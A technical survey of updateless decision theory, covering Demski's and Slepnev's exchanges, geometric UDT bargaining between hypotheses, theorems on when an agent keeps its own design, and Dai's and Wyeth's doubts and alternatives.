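Demski gives an example in which nearly everyone would want the agent to learn. Suppose people can build an updateless AI system and want it to use their own prior, but can't tell which of two candidates is theirs. The system will be able to find out. If it gave each candidate a permanent weight of one half, its choices could be disastrous judged by the correct prior.

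Slepnev objected that ordinary UDT already handles this. Suppose one envelope contains $100 and opening the other costs $10,000, and a long computation would reveal which is which. The designer can write the prior so that the computation's result determines which envelope holds the money. An updateless agent then runs the computation and opens the right envelope if it has enough time, and otherwise opens neither.

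Demski answered with an agent that doesn't know whether it values puppies or rainbows. Its prior gives each an even chance, and it will later learn which it values. Filling the world with rainbows is worth 100 if it values rainbows, filling the world with puppies is worth 90 if it values puppies, and the wrong choice is worth nothing. Waiting to learn and then choosing accordingly has an expected value of ½ × 100 + ½ × 90 = 95, while always making rainbows has an expected value of only 50, so an agent following UDT learns what it values and acts on it.

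But each set of values might also count what happens in the world where the other set is correct. Always making rainbows then scores 200 if rainbows matter and nothing if puppies do, for an average of 100. Making whatever turns out to matter still averages 95, since each set of values is satisfied in only one of the two worlds. The agent therefore makes rainbows even after learning that puppies are what matters. Slepnev doubted that such "nosy neighbour" values make sense. Demski replied that the mathematics permits them, and that a broad prior contains a lot of nonsense anyway.

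### Bargaining between hypotheses

Another way to limit how much an agent sacrifices is to let its hypotheses bargain. Imagine that the agent has $500, that Omega will make its offer five times on the same coin, and that the agent wants the highest product of its final wealth on tails and its final wealth on heads. If it agrees to pay k times, the product is

(500 − 100k)(500 + 10,000k).

This is 250,000 for k = 0, about 6.15 million for k = 2 and 6.1 million for k = 3, so the agent pays twice. Maximising the average would make it pay all five times and leave it with nothing on tails.

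Demski turned the idea into a concrete proposal in *Geometric UDT*. The agent divides its prior into hypotheses and works out what it would get under each if it updated on everything. It then chooses the policy with the highest product of gains over these amounts. The toy calculation measured wealth from zero. If gains are instead measured from what the updating agent would have, paying in a single counterfactual mugging brings only a $100 loss under the hypothesis that the digit is even. The agent therefore refuses to pay if "even" and "odd" count as separate hypotheses.

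The agent accepts if each side has something to offer. Suppose Omega also makes the reverse offer on the same digit, asking for $100 if the digit is odd and paying $10,000 if it is even. An agent that accepts both offers gains $9,900 under either hypothesis. The designer still has to decide how to divide the prior. If one hypothesis covers both parities, the proposal is the same as ordinary UDT, and the agent also pays when Omega makes only one offer.

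### When would UDT keep its own design?

The main reason for using initial beliefs is that an agent that doesn't use them will want to replace itself with one that does. This assumes that an updateless agent would want to stay as it is, which nobody had proved. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) give some first theorems, which they call sketches. In their model, the agent can take certain actions that fix in advance how it will respond to other observations. They ask when the agent would strictly prefer such an action to leaving the later choice open.

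Demski and colleagues assume that an outcome depends only on how an agent ends up behaving, not on whether it modified itself to behave that way. Every policy that involves self-modification then has an equally good counterpart that produces the same behavior without it, so UDT1.1, which chooses a whole policy at once, never strictly prefers to modify itself. They find this result unsatisfying because UDT1.1 settles everything in one calculation and never has to trust a later decision. A realistic agent can't foresee all its choices, so its trust in later decisions has to rest on a general understanding of how it will make them.

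Their main theorem is about UDT1, Dai's 2009 algorithm, which chooses one response at a time. It requires five assumptions:

- Each self-modification fixes one response to one other observation, and can't force a further self-modification.
- A self-modification is worth exactly as much as an action that looks the same from outside but changes nothing, given that the agent would respond in the fixed way anyway.
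- When the agent supposes that its later response will be part of the best combination of responses, it expects at least as much utility as that combination would bring.
- The agent is certain that the response that looks best by itself is also the one that belongs to the best combination.
- The agent is certain that it will follow UDT1.

Suppose the agent considers fixing its response to some later observation in advance. By the second assumption, this is worth no more than some pair of responses without self-modification, and so no more than the best such pair. By the third, the agent expects to do at least as well by leaving the later response to a rule that picks the best pair. By the last two assumptions, UDT1 is such a rule and the agent will follow it. The agent therefore gains nothing by fixing its response in advance.

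The fourth assumption excludes games like Dai's with two copies, where UDT1 fails to coordinate with itself. Demski and colleagues are more concerned about the third, which they compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* claims that a weaker condition is enough for an agent that learns.

The second assumption is also substantial. In 2024 a reader argued that an updateless agent might not endorse its later self, because its earlier and later decisions can correlate with different things. When a person decides how to program an AI system, that decision probably resembles the decisions of other people. If the system faces the same choice a thousand years later, its decision may resemble those of other advanced systems. Fixing the choice early could then have different consequences from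 leaving it open, even if the resulting behaviour is the same. Demski replied that any theorem of this kind needs assumptions, and that he would expect to need one that rules out such cases.

None of the theorems covers the digit-of-pi case, because they all assume a single coherent prior that needs no correction from further calculation. Demski and colleagues write that the "prior" of an agent still working out its mathematics is "terrible". The first prices in a logical inductor can be almost anything, so promises based on them would be arbitrary.

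They hope that such an agent could act as though it had updated whenever this does no harm, and illustrate the idea with a coin of unknown bias. Omega shows the agent some practice tosses before the real one, asks for $10 on heads, and offers $100 on tails. In one version, Omega considers only what the agent would do after seeing those practice tosses. The agent should then use them to estimate the coin's bias, and pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11. In the other version, Omega considers what the agent would do after each sequence of practice tosses it might have seen. The agent should then pay regardless of what it saw, because the coin is fair on average.

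So a UDT agent ignores evidence only where Omega also ignores it in making its prediction. To apply this to mathematics, we need to say what counts as an observation when an agent is only thinking. Demski and colleagues suggest treating the agent's entire state of belief as the observation. A logical inductor's beliefs are the prices it assigns to sentences, but a sentence describing all of those prices is too long for the inductor to have priced yet. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modification that gives such sentences probabilities. Demski and colleagues conjecture that this modification and some further conditions would allow a theorem for agents uncertain about mathematics.

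### Testing a theory by what it earns

Demski has also defended updatelessness without relying on self-modification. Demski thinks we should judge a decision theory as a designer would, by putting its decision procedure into a problem and seeing how much it earns on average. The procedure may run several times in one problem, including on cases that Omega only imagines. On a more common view, a decision theory is advice for somebody who is already in a situation. Theories that update and theories that don't then seem to address different questions, namely which act is best and which policy is best, respectively. Wyeth holds a view similar to this one.

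Demski considers such a test meaningful only if the probabilities given to the procedure match what then happens. The smoking lesion problem fails this requirement for a causal agent. The agent is told that smoking is correlated with the lesion, but causal agents smoke whether they have the lesion or not, so the statistic can't be true of them. Counterfactual mugging with a coin meets the requirement, and agents that pay earn more on average. Demski also describes a stricter requirement that favours theories that update, by which the agent's beliefs must be accurate even in the cases that Omega only imagines.

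He acknowledges that this defence has a drawback. The problem gives the agent only its current beliefs, so an updateless procedure must get its prior from somewhere else, and he asks which mathematical truths that prior should already include. The question is unavoidable with a digit of pi. If we run Nesov's problem many times with the 10,000th digit, the agent that pays loses $100 every time. If we pick a new digit at random for each run, the same agent gains about $4,950 on average. The test therefore favours paying only if we have already decided to treat the 10,000th digit as a random pick from many.

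### Dai's doubts and Wyeth's alternative

By 2023 Dai was no longer sure that UDT was on the right track. It had seemed a clear advance because it dealt with several problems at once, and he hadn't expected the remaining problems to stay open for so long. He thought the work might have achieved more by showing philosophers that decision theory is more puzzling than they had realised.

One of his puzzles challenges the idea that every agent would want to become updateless. In a population of 90% UDT agents and 10% causal agents, random pairs play a single Prisoner's Dilemma without knowing each other's type. With the payoffs used earlier (2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 3 for a lone defector and 0 for its victim), the UDT agents do better if they all cooperate than if they all defect, so they cooperate and average 1.8. The causal agents defect and average 2.8, so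 they have no reason to adopt UDT. Slepnev thought that the game favours whichever group is smaller, but Dai pointed out that a lone UDT agent among causal agents gains no such advantage.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of learning agents, was more favourable. She thought none of the attempts to formalise UDT was correct, but that later results largely support the intuition behind it. Dai was reluctant to rely on a research programme at such an early stage.

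Wyeth's alternative is an evidential agent that chooses policies. It looks ahead to the problems it may face, uses everything it currently knows to decide which commitments would be best, and binds itself to them. It is not bound by commitments that it would have made when it knew less. If it hears of Omega's scheme before computing the digit, it commits to paying and keeps that commitment, but if it has already computed the digit, it refuses.

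This agent should do well in any Newcomb-like problem that it anticipates. Each time it makes a commitment, it can also use the mathematics it has done so far, so an early mistake does less damage if the agent corrects it before committing. But Wyeth admits that the agent may start to modify itself as soon as it is created, when it knows almost nothing, and would then have many of UDT's problems. Evidential decision theory doesn't endorse itself either, so a series of modifications might lead to a policy that nobody can understand. Wyeth accepts that his proposal is not a clean decision theory, and suspects there may be no better general theory.
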